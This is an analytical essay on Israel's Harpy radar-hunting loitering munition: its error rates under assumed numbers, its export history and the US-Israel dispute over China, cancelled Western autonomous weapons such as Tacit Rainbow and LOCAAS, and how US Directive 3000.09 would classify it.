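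We can't estimate the Harpy's error rate from either accident. Both pilots fired because a radar was tracking them, whereas a Harpy has no one aboard to protect and so doesn't need to fire first. A crew could also leave the Patriot radar out of the Harpy's library of target radars.

The Najaf strike shows that having a person choose the target is not enough if that person has little more than the radar signal to go on. An operator who approved a Harpy's targets from the signal alone could have made the same mistake. Extra information, such as a camera picture or an up-to-date map of friendly batteries, would help whether a person or a computer uses it.

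Aircrews also make errors easier to discover. Central Command announced the Najaf strike the next day, investigated it, and could warn other pilots. A Harpy crew may never learn what its drone hit, so it may not know to correct the library before the next launch.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

If a weapon examines enough possible targets, even a very unlikely failure can be expected to happen sometimes. The Defense Science Board makes this point about Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over Iraq within reach of about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. A Harpy has more chances to misjudge a target than a HARM because it searches a wider area for longer.

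A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real weapon. Suppose there is one non-target emitter, such as a civilian radar, in every 1,000 square kilometres. The drone searches 5,000 square kilometres, a square about 71 kilometres on each side. Each non-target emitter has a 0.4 chance of transmitting while the drone is listening, and the drone wrongly matches 0.02 of those that transmit. The expected number of false matches per sortie is then:

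5,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.04

That is 2 false matches in 50 sorties. For a missile, the figures might be 50 square kilometres and a 0.1 chance that each emitter transmits.

| Case | Area searched | Chance each non-target emitter transmits | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, wide search | 5,000 sq km | 0.4 | 0.04 per sortie |
| Drone, narrow search | 1,000 sq km | 0.4 | 0.008 per sortie |
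| Missile | 50 sq km | 0.1 | 0.0001 per shot |

The drone on a wide search makes 400 times as many false matches as the missile, although both recognise signals equally well. The drone searches an area 100 times as large, and each emitter is four times as likely to transmit while the drone is listening. A real missile would usually make even fewer false matches, because the pilot has aimed it at a particular radar.

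Cutting the search area to 1,000 square kilometres reduces false matches to a fifth, which supports Crootof's reply. But how much the attacker gains depends on whether the planners know where the radars are. Suppose the wide area contains three real targets, each with a 0.3 chance of transmitting and a 0.9 chance of a match if it does. A drone would then make an average of 3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.81 correct matches per sortie, and about 95 percent of all its matches would be correct. If the planners know which fifth of the area holds the three radars, they can search only there and raise that share to 99 percent. If they pick a fifth at random, correct and false matches both fall to a fifth on average, so the share stays at 95 percent, and fewer drones hit the wrong radar only because fewer hit any radar at all.

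Air-defence crews who expect radar-hunting weapons transmit as little as possible, which also raises the error rate. In 1999 The Independent reported that some analysts suspected Yugoslavia of holding back its defences to tempt NATO into riskier daytime raids. An IAI executive told Janes that the company designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. If the chance of each real target transmitting falls from 0.3 to 0.02 and civilian radars transmit as often as before, expected correct matches drop to 0.054 per sortie while expected false matches stay at 0.04. Only about 57 percent of matches are then correct.

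The drone recognises signals as well as before, but most sorties now find nothing, and more than two in five of the remaining matches are wrong. The number of wrong strikes also rises, because a Harpy can dive only once and is now less likely to hit a real target first. If every match in the area is equally likely to come first, the chance that a sortie ends on a non-target emitter rises from about 2.6 to about 3.8 percent. A force that tests its drones against radars that transmit freely could therefore badly misjudge how they will perform against an enemy that limits its transmissions.

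If drones make an average of 2 false matches in 50 sorties, the errors would probably cluster, because drones sent to the same area meet the same emitters each time. If one non-target emitter in fifty always matched and the others never did, the average would still be about 0.04 false matches per sortie. But about nine in ten areas with five non-target emitters would contain no lookalike, so no drone sent there would make a false match. In most of the remaining areas, every sortie would have a 0.4 chance of a false match until a drone destroyed the lookalike. Any other radar of the same model would be at the same risk. If someone notices a repeated error like this, it is easy to fix by changing one library entry or avoiding one site.

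The calculation covers only mistaken identity. A decoy, a military radar on a school roof and a radar that the commander now wants to spare would all count as correct matches. The result also depends on location, because the assumed density of one non-target emitter per 1,000 square kilometres may be too high for a desert and is surely too low for a busy shipping lane.

### Why a clean record would prove little

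IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but publishes no error figures. Neither of the accidents described above involved a Harpy. Even if no mistaken Harpy strike had ever become public, that would be weak evidence that the drone is safe.

The HARM accidents became public in unusual circumstances. One missile landed in a suburb of a friendly capital, whose government complained, and the other hit a battery from the pilot's own country. A mistaken Harpy strike would more often happen on enemy territory during a war. The radar's owner might not know what had hit it, or might not want to admit the loss. The crew that launched the drone might not know it had hit the wrong radar, and their government would have little reason to publish the mistake if it found out.

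Even complete records would be limited evidence of how often the weapon makes false matches. If it averaged 0.04 false matches per sortie and the errors were independent, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of flying 50 sorties without one. If errors cluster, a clean record over one region is even less informative, because there may simply be no radar there that resembles a target.

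## Who bought, copied and used these weapons, and what did others object to?

Despite these risks, four foreign governments had ordered the Harpy by 1999. The United States later quarrelled with Israel over the drones Israel had sold to China. That dispute helps test the defensive condition, because American officials examined the weapon closely and looked for reasons to object to the deal.

### Uncertain origins

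Accounts differ on where the Harpy's design came from. In one, the South African arms maker Kentron sold IAI the plans for its ARD-10 loitering drone in the late 1980s. In another, the Harpy descends from an anti-radar drone that the German company Dornier was developing for the German air force. Bayou Renaissance Man (2026), a personal blog, quotes an article that gives the German version, and adds that Israel also bought the South African design.

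The German version doesn't fit the dates. According to the quoted article, Dornier's project ended partly because the Soviet Union collapsed, and Israel bought details of the design only afterwards. The collapse came in 1991, two years after the first Harpy test, so the German design may have helped with later versions but can't have been the starting point. The South African version fits the dates but rests on later press accounts. Either way, engineers outside Israel were also working on a drone to hunt radars.

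### The buyers

The most systematic public record of the sales is SIPRI's *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, a register of Israeli arms exports from 1995 to 2005. South Korea's order for 100 is the only Harpy order whose size SIPRI does not mark as an estimate. FlightGlobal reports that the South Korean army paid about $50 million, deployed the drones and then negotiated for roughly 100 more. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, by Shichor (2005), a political scientist at the University of Haifa, gives the fullest account for China.

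| Buyer | Number ordered (SIPRI) | Year of order (SIPRI) | Deliveries (SIPRI) | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 50 | about 1998 | 1998–99 | Shichor: $55–70 million for about 100 |
| India | about 40 | 1997 | 1999–2000 | none given |
| South Korea | 100 | 1997 | 1998–2000 | FlightGlobal: about $50 million |
| Turkey | about 108 | 1999 | 2001–04 | SIPRI: probably $76 million |

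The sources disagree most about China. Flight International dates the purchase to 1994, while Shichor writes that the two countries negotiated it in the mid-1990s and that Israel had sold about 100 drones by 1999. The prices other buyers paid support Shichor's number. South Korea paid about $500,000 per drone and Turkey about $700,000. At a total of $55–70 million, China would have paid about the same per drone for 100, but at least $1.1 million each for 50. The comparison is rough because the prices may include launchers, spare parts and training. A contract signed in 1994 and delivered several years later, or two separate orders, would explain most of the conflicting dates.

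Online weapons catalogues are less reliable. Deagel, for example, lists Azerbaijan as a Harpy operator without giving a number, and omits Turkey, the largest buyer in SIPRI's register.

These governments may have wanted the Harpy for wars they would not start. South Korea, for instance, would need to suppress North Korean air defences if the North invaded. But hunting radars is a form of attack even in a defensive war, so these purchases conflict with the defensive condition.

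### The dispute over China

The Harpy dispute followed an earlier one over the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that gives early warning of distant aircraft. Israel agreed to supply it to China in 1996. According to Evron's *Between Beijing and Washington* (2013), the United States argued that the system would tilt the military balance in the Taiwan Strait and could increase American casualties in a war there. Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000 and later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation, as Flight International reported.

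The Harpy sale had caused much less trouble. Shichor writes that when Israel told Washington about it in the 1990s, American officials were upset but did not explicitly object. But according to UPI's *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004), an Israeli newspaper reported that Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, had told associates that Israel never reported the sale or got approval for it.

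In July 2002, an American newspaper reported that several of the drones had appeared in a Chinese military exercise in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. In January 2003, Israel suspended negotiations on new arms exports to China. Israeli officials also promised not to export anything that could harm American security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S* (2003).

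China then asked Israel to renew its stock of Harpy spare parts. Shichor writes that Israel agreed and informed Washington, and that Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. Shichor and UPI both describe components, though many later accounts say that China sent back the drones themselves.

By December the Pentagon believed that IAI was going to upgrade the drones, not just repair them. It demanded that Israel keep the parts, although they belonged to China. Amos Yaron, the top civil servant in Israel's defence ministry, told a parliamentary committee that the work was only "about spare parts, nothing beyond that". But another Israeli defence official told UPI that the original agreement covered both maintenance and upgrading.

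The Harpy had no American components, so the United States could not block the work in the usual way, by refusing permission to re-export them. But it had other leverage, including $2 billion a year in defence aid (Reuters, *Israel says crisis defused with US on arms exports*, 2005). The Pentagon cut weapons and technology transfers to Israel in June 2005, according to The Washington Times (2005). It also suspended cooperation with Israel on the fighter that became the F-35 and demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China, according to Israeli press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. Evron adds that Washington wanted Israel to remove the officials responsible, including Yaron.

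The two defence ministers signed a classified memorandum on 12 August 2005, according to The Forward's *Israel miffed over lingering China flap*, and their ministries announced an understanding four days later. A Pentagon spokesman said that the two governments would consult but that the United States would have no veto over Israeli arms sales. Evron describes an arrangement much closer to a veto, in which Israel needed American approval to export any military goods, or civilian technology with military uses, to China. His account seems closer to how the arrangement worked, since Israel stopped selling arms to China altogether. Israel also passed a stricter export control law in 2007.

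It is still unclear what happened to the parts. In May 2005, Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that IAI would not upgrade the drones and that Washington had dropped its demand to confiscate them. A month later, Haaretz reported that Israel would not return the components and expected to pay compensation, according to the Arms Control Association. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports* includes both the earlier news that Washington had withdrawn the confiscation demand and a note that Israel eventually met the American demand not to send the drones back. In both accounts, China did not get its upgrade.

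### Did anyone object to the autonomy?

American officials' public objections during the dispute concerned China's military capabilities and Israel's conduct, not the lack of a human operator. In 2004 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that China's Harpys threatened command centres on Taiwan and American forces in the region. The Arms Control Association reports that officials feared the upgrade would add sensors that could find radars even when switched off. Pentagon officials also complained that Israel had misled them. After leaving office, Feith told The Forward that he and his colleagues had been "concerned globally about China’s military buildup and advanced arms sales to China".

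The agreement's joint statement, reproduced in *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), also focuses on "technology security", which here means keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. In 2005, Japan's foreign minister also asked Israel to stop selling arms to East Asia, which Shichor takes to have meant China.

These governments overlooked the Harpy's autonomy even though it was public knowledge. During the dispute, FlightGlobal described how the weapon patrols and attacks on its own. Shichor called it an "autonomous weapon system" in an article about the diplomacy.

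The upgrade might even have given people closer control of the drones. Flight International reported in January 2005 that IAI was planning an improved Harpy with a camera and a data link for assigning targets remotely. It did not say that China's upgrade would include the data link. If it would have, the United States accepted, at least grudgingly, the sale of a drone without an operator and then blocked an upgrade that could have added one. The sensors alone, however, would explain Washington's alarm.

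American silence on autonomy is limited evidence, because the memorandum is classified and officials may have raised the issue privately. They also had little need to raise it, since the threat to Taiwan was a stronger argument and Congress already cared about it. Governments had barely begun to discuss autonomous weapons as a separate problem, and the Pentagon did not issue its first policy on them until 2012. Still, if officials had believed that no one should sell a weapon that picks its own targets for attack, they should have objected to the original sale at least as strongly as to the upgrade. By Shichor's account, they objected more strongly to the upgrade.

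### Copies in China and Taiwan

China kept developing such weapons without the upgrade. In 2017 a Chinese exhibitor showed a mock-up of the ASN-301 at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, cited a Janes report that the ASN-301 looked virtually identical to the Harpy, with the same triangular wing, rear propeller and launch container. Evron cites unconfirmed reports that Israel's arms deals with China in the 1980s and 1990s included manufacturing know-how as well as hardware. If the Harpy deal did too, Chinese engineers would have had that know-how to work from as well as the finished drones.

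Dombe describes the ASN-301 as flying into hostile airspace, waiting until it detects a radar, then homing in and destroying it. The description mentions no operator at any step. This suggests China copied the Harpy's method as well as its shape, but a short description of a mock-up isn't enough to establish whether the finished weapon has a data link or how the Chinese military would use it.

Taiwan, which the United States was trying to protect, also built a radar-hunting drone, the Chien Hsiang. Its state weapons institute, NCSIST, first exhibited the drone in 2017. Two years later the air force announced a five-year programme worth NT$80 billion, about $2.5 billion, to acquire anti-radiation drones. A trailer carries 12 of them in launch boxes. NCSIST says the design is its own and any resemblance to the Harpy is a coincidence. Shichor reported in 2005 that Israel had sold Taiwan an improved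 Harpy, but gave no details.

Published figures for the Chien Hsiang may be unreliable. One is an endurance of 100 hours, but at top speed the drone would cover its reported range of 1,000 kilometres in less than six. Public descriptions also don't make clear what its operator does. Its radar-homing seeker would let it work as the Harpy does, and NCSIST has shown a version with a sensor ball under the nose, probably for cameras. A camera could let a person check the target before the strike, but only if the drone has a working link to that person.

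Taiwan's programme makes it harder to interpret the American campaign against China's Harpys as opposition to autonomous attack, because the kind of drone that seemed threatening in China's hands was considered a sensible purchase for Taiwan.

### Combat claims

A confirmed Harpy strike would show that an armed force was willing to rely on the weapon in war as well as store it. IAI and its American partner, Palladyne AI, say in a joint announcement that the Harpy and the Harop are "combat-proven" and played a "pivotal role in establishing air superiority", but they do not name a war or say which drone did what. The difference matters because a successful strike by the Harop, which an operator controls, would not show whether armed forces let a machine choose its targets.

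Azerbaijan was well known for using Harops against Armenian forces, including their air defences, in the 2020 war. The evidence that it also had Harpys is much weaker. Deagel's entry gives no number or date, and SIPRI's register, which ends in 2005, records no Azerbaijani order. A news report of an "Israeli suicide drone" hitting an Armenian missile battery would therefore most likely describe a Harop. It remains unconfirmed whether any Harpy selected a target autonomously in that war.

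The evidence that India used the Harpy is stronger, because SIPRI records deliveries to India in 1999 and 2000. During its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, the targets the Harpy is designed to hit. But Pakistan's military said the drones it shot down were Harops, which can also hit a radar if an operator sees it. Harpy use is plausible, but neither government's statement establishes that a drone chose a radar without an operator.

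The argument that Israel used the Harpy in its 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran rests mostly on opportunity. Israel operates the drone and had good reason to use it against Iranian radars. When the companies announced their partnership in June 2026, a few months after the second war began, they did not mention success against Iran, although it would have been excellent advertising. Military secrecy may explain their silence. Neither Israel's motive nor the companies' general claims confirm that Israel used a Harpy against Iran, let alone how the drone chose its target.

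The original Harpy has no known operator-controlled mode, so convincing proof that one had struck a radar would be good evidence that no person had selected that radar. If one of the later drones had struck it, an investigator would also need to know how the crew had set the drone to judge this.

### An offer to the United States

The United States, which once tried to keep the Harpy out of Chinese workshops, is now a possible customer for it. On 8 June 2026 IAI gave Palladyne AI, a technology company based in Salt Lake City, exclusive rights to make and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the American military. Palladyne will adapt the drones and make parts of them in the United States, while IAI supplies engineering support and key subsystems. According to Quartr's *Palladyne AI (PDYN) Investor update summary* (2026), the exclusivity lasts up to ten years, and Palladyne pays IAI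 a royalty but nothing upfront.

Palladyne planned to begin with an Army competition for a long-range precision munition. According to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026), the Army wanted a weapon that could strike air-defence systems more than 100 kilometres away, and expected to award a prototype agreement worth $100–200 million in October 2026. The Army did not ask for a weapon that homes on radar signals. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, said he would offer that ability as an extra and "maybe somebody will bite and maybe they won't".

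No American order for Harpys appears to have followed so far. Palladyne began work on an Air Force Research Laboratory contract in July, but *Palladyne AI begins AFRL contract to integrate autonomous defence systems* (Singsit, 2026) describes it as an effort to coordinate autonomous systems, not to buy Harpys. Even if Palladyne won the Army competition, the Army would not necessarily have accepted automatic attack, because it could choose the Harop and leave the choice of target to an operator.

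Palladyne also wants to add its SwarmOS software, which would let the drones share sensor data with each other, other vehicles and control consoles. This could make a Harpy operator-supervised if someone at a console could see the target and stop the dive in time. Palladyne advertises "human-on-the-loop decision-making" for its software in general. But the same connection could let one drone's detection trigger attacks by several others, with no one reviewing any of the strikes. Wolff's description is consistent with both possibilities.

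The partnership drew one complaint about autonomy, in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions*, classes the deal as a hazard because the weapons can identify and engage targets independently. A computer program wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view, so it carries less weight than an objection from a government.

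### How much each kind of acceptance proves

The best evidence that a state accepts automatic attack would be an official authorising a weapon while knowing that no person would pick the individual radar. No such decision about the Harpy seems to be public. The closest is Israel's permission to export it, which is weak evidence. Evron explains that until 2006 the defence ministry unit that licensed arms exports also promoted them, and that it refused licences mainly because of the risk that technology would reach hostile countries. A licence from that unit shows that Israel was content with the customer, but not that anyone had considered whether a machine should choose targets in an attack.

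Combat use ranks next as evidence, especially repeated use by a force that had alternatives. Unlike a ministry that only stores the drones, a commander who launches a Harpy takes responsibility for whatever it finds. For now this evidence is weaker than the companies' advertising suggests, because the companies do not separate Harpy strikes from Harop strikes.

Purchases are much better documented than use, but they are weaker evidence because a buyer may keep a weapon in reserve or allow it only under narrow rules. A buyer of the original Harpy, though, can't leave the autonomous mode switched off. South Korea's negotiations for a second batch are especially informative because its army already had the first in service and knew what it was buying.

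Lack of protest is the weakest evidence. Governments stay silent about most weapons that other countries buy, often because they have not noticed or have more urgent complaints. Whether such silence has any legal weight is a separate question. The American silence on autonomy in 2004 and 2005 is slightly stronger evidence, because the Pentagon had studied this drone and was willing to punish a close ally over it.

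## Why did similar weapons stay rare or gain an operator?

Although the Harpy found buyers, few countries fielded a weapon like it. In their 2017 survey for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves. All four were Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. All but the original Harpy also had a mode with an operator. Operators remotely controlled the large majority of the other loitering munitions they surveyed, which did not include those that stay up for less than 30 minutes.

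The United States, Britain and Germany all began developing loitering munitions that would attack on their own, then cancelled them. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, along with technical problems and cost. If they are right, this is the best evidence so far that armed forces refuse to automate attack. But their only example is the US Air Force's reported reluctance to have a weapon it could not control at all times. For this they cite *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), a history of guided weapons from CSBA, a Washington think tank. They also write that it would be interesting to learn more about the debate behind the cancellations, so they evidently did not consider the matter settled.

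One way to check their explanation is to ask whether each weapon would have been cancelled even if a person had chosen its targets. If so, its cancellation is poor evidence for the defensive condition.

### Two radar hunters that failed anyway

Tacit Rainbow was an American missile that would have hunted radars much as the Harpy does, and work on it began by 1980. Bombers or fighters would have launched it in swarms ahead of the main attack, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. In Vietnam, missile crews had defeated radar-homing weapons by switching their radars off and on. Tacit Rainbow could keep circling until the radar came back on or the fuel ran out. Air Power Australia, a defence analysis site, calls it a "harassment weapon", since a battery that stayed silent to avoid it would not attack the bombers either.

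The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) describes a project that went badly from the start. In 1981 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Northrop to finish development by July 1983, at a target cost of $110.9 million. By 1983 the Air Force knew that the design did not meet the specification, but it carried on. It did not clearly define what it needed the missile to do until 1985. In 1986 it rewrote the contract, added work and capped its own costs at $372.2 million. Northrop passed the cap in early 1989 and expected to overshoot it by $100 million. The auditors also found weak quality control.

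GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, also reports that the missile proved unreliable in tests. The defence secretary cancelled it in December 1990, though the Air Force's museum dates the cancellation to 1991 and attributes it to "budget reasons". By then the estimated cost of the programme, including production, was about $4 billion.

Neither group of auditors recorded an objection to the missile's autonomy, but that alone proves little, because they were examining contracts, costs and tests and had little reason to ask who should choose a target. The Inspector General does not explain why the Navy left the programme in April 1989.

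The Air Force's own behaviour is better evidence. It openly ran the project from a "Joint Tactical Autonomous Weapons System Program Office", and in January 1990 it hired a second company, Raytheon, to produce the missile as well. GAO complained that the Air Force planned to commit to production before tests had shown that the missile worked. According to GAO, $84 million in procurement money was still available when the project was cancelled. An air force that refused to automate attack would not have been in such a hurry, so Tacit Rainbow counts against a real institutional limit, even though the missile never entered service.

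Dornier's drone for the German air force, the DAR (*Drohne Anti-Radar*), dates from the early 1980s. It could fly for three hours, and a single truck could carry up to 18. The crew would load descriptions of the target radars before launch, as a Harpy crew does. The drone would also imitate a larger aircraft so that enemy batteries would waste missiles on it.

Dornier never built a workable seeker for its radar-hunting drone. Then the Cold War ended, and Germany cancelled the project in 1994. Adding an operator would not have helped, because the drone had no other way to find a radar. Without a working weapon, German officers never had to act on any doubts they may have had about its autonomy.

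### LOCAAS and the data link

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is much better evidence of restraint. It was a small American munition that would search 50 square kilometres for missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and armoured vehicles. It scanned the ground with a laser and compared what it found with a stored catalogue of targets.

The Air Force had a good reason to want it. According to CSBA, researchers after the 1991 Gulf War could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, although aircrews had claimed to have destroyed about 100. Many cheap munitions, each searching a different area of desert, might do better.

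CSBA reports that target recognition, which had looked like the hardest part of the project, went surprisingly well. In three free-flight tests, the munition found, identified and tracked mobile ground targets. Its expected unit price rose from $33,000, in 1998 dollars, to about $75,000 in late 2005, still far below that of a cruise missile.

Even so, the Air Force insisted on adding a data link so that a person could stay involved. CSBA attributes this to an unsettling contrast with laser-guided bombs, which usually fall for less than 30 seconds and which an operator can spoil until the last moment by switching off the laser. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* called the munition the Air Force's top armament development priority, but added that its future might depend on a "man-in-the-loop". On 21 October 2005 its maker, Lockheed Martin, tested a version with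 an operator in the loop. It flew more than 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) in about 15 minutes, and the company said it was successfully redirected in flight (Aerospace News, *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS*, 2005).

Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* notes that the link was especially useful against moving targets, so caution may not have been the only reason for it. Still, the Air Force required a human operator for a weapon designed to attack without one.

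The cancellation is harder to interpret. CSBA blames a "cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". But by late 2005 the munition had an operator, which should have met that objection, and the Air Force still let the project lapse. Senior officers may have distrusted the weapon even with an operator, thought it had become too expensive, or had more urgent needs in Iraq and Afghanistan, where there were few enemy missile launchers to hunt. CSBA wrote before the project formally ended, and inferred the officers' motives mainly from the demand for a data link.

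CSBA's other example is even weaker. The US Army dropped a similar weapon, the Loitering Attack Missile, but CSBA only asks whether the same worries were responsible. It concedes that cost may have contributed, and the Army raised concerns about the price in its budget documents.

The Air Force hurried to produce Tacit Rainbow, which had no operator, but demanded one for LOCAAS. Both were offensive weapons, so the defensive condition cannot explain the difference. The type of target might explain it, because Tacit Rainbow matched radar signals, while LOCAAS had to tell a missile launcher from other vehicles by its shape. Attitudes may also have changed in the years between, as commanders grew used to bombs they could control almost until impact.

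### Brimstone, an automatic attack weapon that stayed in service

Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone suggests that Western armed forces are sometimes willing to automate attack. In 2017, SIPRI described it as the only guided munition in service that could select its own targets, though it classed loitering munitions separately.

The operator gives the missile an area to search, after considering whether civilians or friendly troops are in it. The missile uses its radar to look for armoured vehicles, and the radar images are reportedly sharp enough for it to rule out buses, cars and buildings. No one approves the individual vehicle. Unlike most of the Harpy's targets, an armoured vehicle usually has people inside.

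The operator can instead guide the missile with a laser pointed at a particular vehicle. SIPRI describes the laser as optional and mentions no British rule requiring it in every attack. Such a rule would be good evidence of restraint, but the option alone doesn't show that Britain distrusted the autonomous mode. A pilot may just want to hit one vehicle out of several, or something that the missile would otherwise reject.

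A European air force was willing to own Brimstone, a missile that can select crewed vehicles as targets by itself. It is a limited precedent for the Harpy because it does not loiter for hours.

### Why IAI gave the Harop an operator

IAI kept the automatic Harpy and added the Harop, which has a camera and an operator. At least four motives could explain the Harop's design.

One reason to add an operator is that radars switch off. An operator with a camera can find a silent radar, which a Harpy cannot, if the radar is in view and the operator recognises it. This advantage is real but perhaps too small to justify a new weapon, since silencing a radar is often all that is needed.

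A better explanation is that a weapon with an operator can attack a wider range of targets. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops, reportedly in the mode with an operator, to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. According to SIPRI, the targets included artillery, air defences, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers. A Harpy could not have homed on the runway or the bus, because neither emits radar signals.

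IAI may also have wanted to avoid waste, since a Harpy that finds no target is lost. SIPRI writes that the operator of a weapon like the Harop can send it back to circling or, in some cases, order it to return to base.

The remaining motive is fear of hitting the wrong thing. An operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, which would help with the radar on the school roof. But if this fear had been decisive, IAI would presumably have stopped selling the Harpy. SIPRI observed that weapons were autonomous when attacking air defences but had an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles. Both uses are offensive, so the difference depends on the target.

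The bus strike also shows that adding an operator does not always narrow what a weapon attacks. Brimstone's software would reportedly have rejected a bus as a target, while the Harop's operator could choose one. The passengers may well have been lawful targets.

### Operators who may be optional

Loitering munitions have spread quickly since SIPRI's survey. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that fewer than 10 states produced them in 2017 and nearly 24 did by mid-2022. Most manufacturers say a person must approve each attack, and Bode and Watts found that armed forces did not appear to be using the weapons autonomously. These figures cover loitering munitions of every kind, so they do not update SIPRI's count of four.

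In April 2026 ARI named four kinds of weapon in service that can select and engage targets themselves. Three were air and missile defences, and the fourth was "Harpy-class loitering munitions". ARI's list was not exhaustive, but the Harpy is still the usual example of an automatic offensive weapon.

The number of weapons that could attack without an operator may be considerably higher. Bode and Watts found that some munitions sold with an operator appear to have a latent ability to attack without one. Their main example is the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used it to attack militias autonomously a year earlier. STM replied that an operator carries out every mission, but before the panel's report it had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". This is fair evidence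 that the drone had an autonomous mode, but not that anyone used it in Libya.

The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, which the US military uses. Its chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". This is a weaker claim than STM's, since a company can have the technology without installing it.

PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021), a survey of the arms industry by a Dutch peace organisation, singles out loitering munitions as likely to become lethal autonomous weapons. Of the 24 munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue, 14 were designed to attack people and 18 were advertised for use in populated areas. An autonomous mode would be much more dangerous in one of these than in a Harpy, which targets radars.

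Even an operator who is present may not exercise much control. Bode and Watts warn that people under stress may trust a weapon's suggestions too readily, or may know too little about the situation to question them. If a weapon already has an autonomous mode, an army losing its radio links to jamming could be tempted to switch it on. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants officials to certify weapons before awarding contracts. Certification would be a good time to check whether the weapon needs an operator to attack or only uses one by default.

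### Which explanations fit the cancelled weapons

| Weapon | Documented problems | Evidence of an objection to autonomy | Would it have ended even with an operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Rainbow | Unreliable, late and over budget | None; the Air Force was eager to produce it | Almost certainly |
| DAR | No workable seeker; end of the Cold War | None known | Almost certainly |
| LOCAAS | Rising price | The Air Force demanded a data link | It did |
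| Loitering Attack Missile | Concerns about cost | CSBA's suspicion | Unclear |

SIPRI also lists a later German project, the Taifun, and a British one, BLADE, among the cancelled weapons, but gives no separate reason for either cancellation.

Technical failure and cost explain the first two cancellations well, but armed forces sometimes accept serious faults in a weapon they badly need. SIPRI notes that the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone although it had failed its operational tests. The need for a radar hunter varied widely between countries. Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which attacks on air defences had played an important part. Germany no longer faced the enemy the DAR was designed for by the time it gave up on the drone. Weapons like the Harpy may therefore be rare partly because few countries expected to fight that kind of war, and those that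 did could buy one from Israel.

Official doctrine came too late to explain these decisions. In May 2016 Bob Work, the Pentagon official who had promised not to let machines decide to kill, said that autonomy was justified for missions such as air defence but much more problematic in attack. That is about as close as a senior official has come to stating the defensive condition. LOCAAS had already ended in 2007, according to SIPRI, and Tacit Rainbow had ended long before that.

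CSBA's "cultural" explanation is hard to separate from ordinary professional pride. SIPRI cites a survey in which about a third of US Air Force pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly a drone. Human operators chose those drones' targets, so the pilots cannot have been objecting to automated attack. Professional pride may also explain some of the resistance to LOCAAS.

This leaves the data link as the only clear sign of an institutional limit in the four cases, and even there the Air Force seems to have been worried about malfunction. CSBA describes a fear of the robot "running amok", that is, of losing control of the weapon. In a report dated 2010, the office of the Air Force's chief scientist concluded that highly autonomous systems could be built, but that the Air Force could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy without suitable ways to test them. Good enough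 tests might lead an officer with that worry to accept a weapon like LOCAAS, but they would not persuade one who objected to automating attack.

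## How would US policy classify a Harpy?

In November 2012, five years after LOCAAS ended, the Pentagon set out when it would let a weapon choose its own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the policy as Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is the clearest written form of the defensive condition, because it makes approval easier for automatic weapons that defend something against attack. It binds only the US military, so it does not apply to Israel or any foreign owner of Harpys.

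The directive bans no weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander can exercise some judgment over the use of force without choosing each target, by deciding when, where and against which kinds of radar to send a Harpy.

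Where the directive does draw a line is over which weapons need a senior review. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research official. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

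- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft by engaging materiel targets, when an attack is very fast or comes in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
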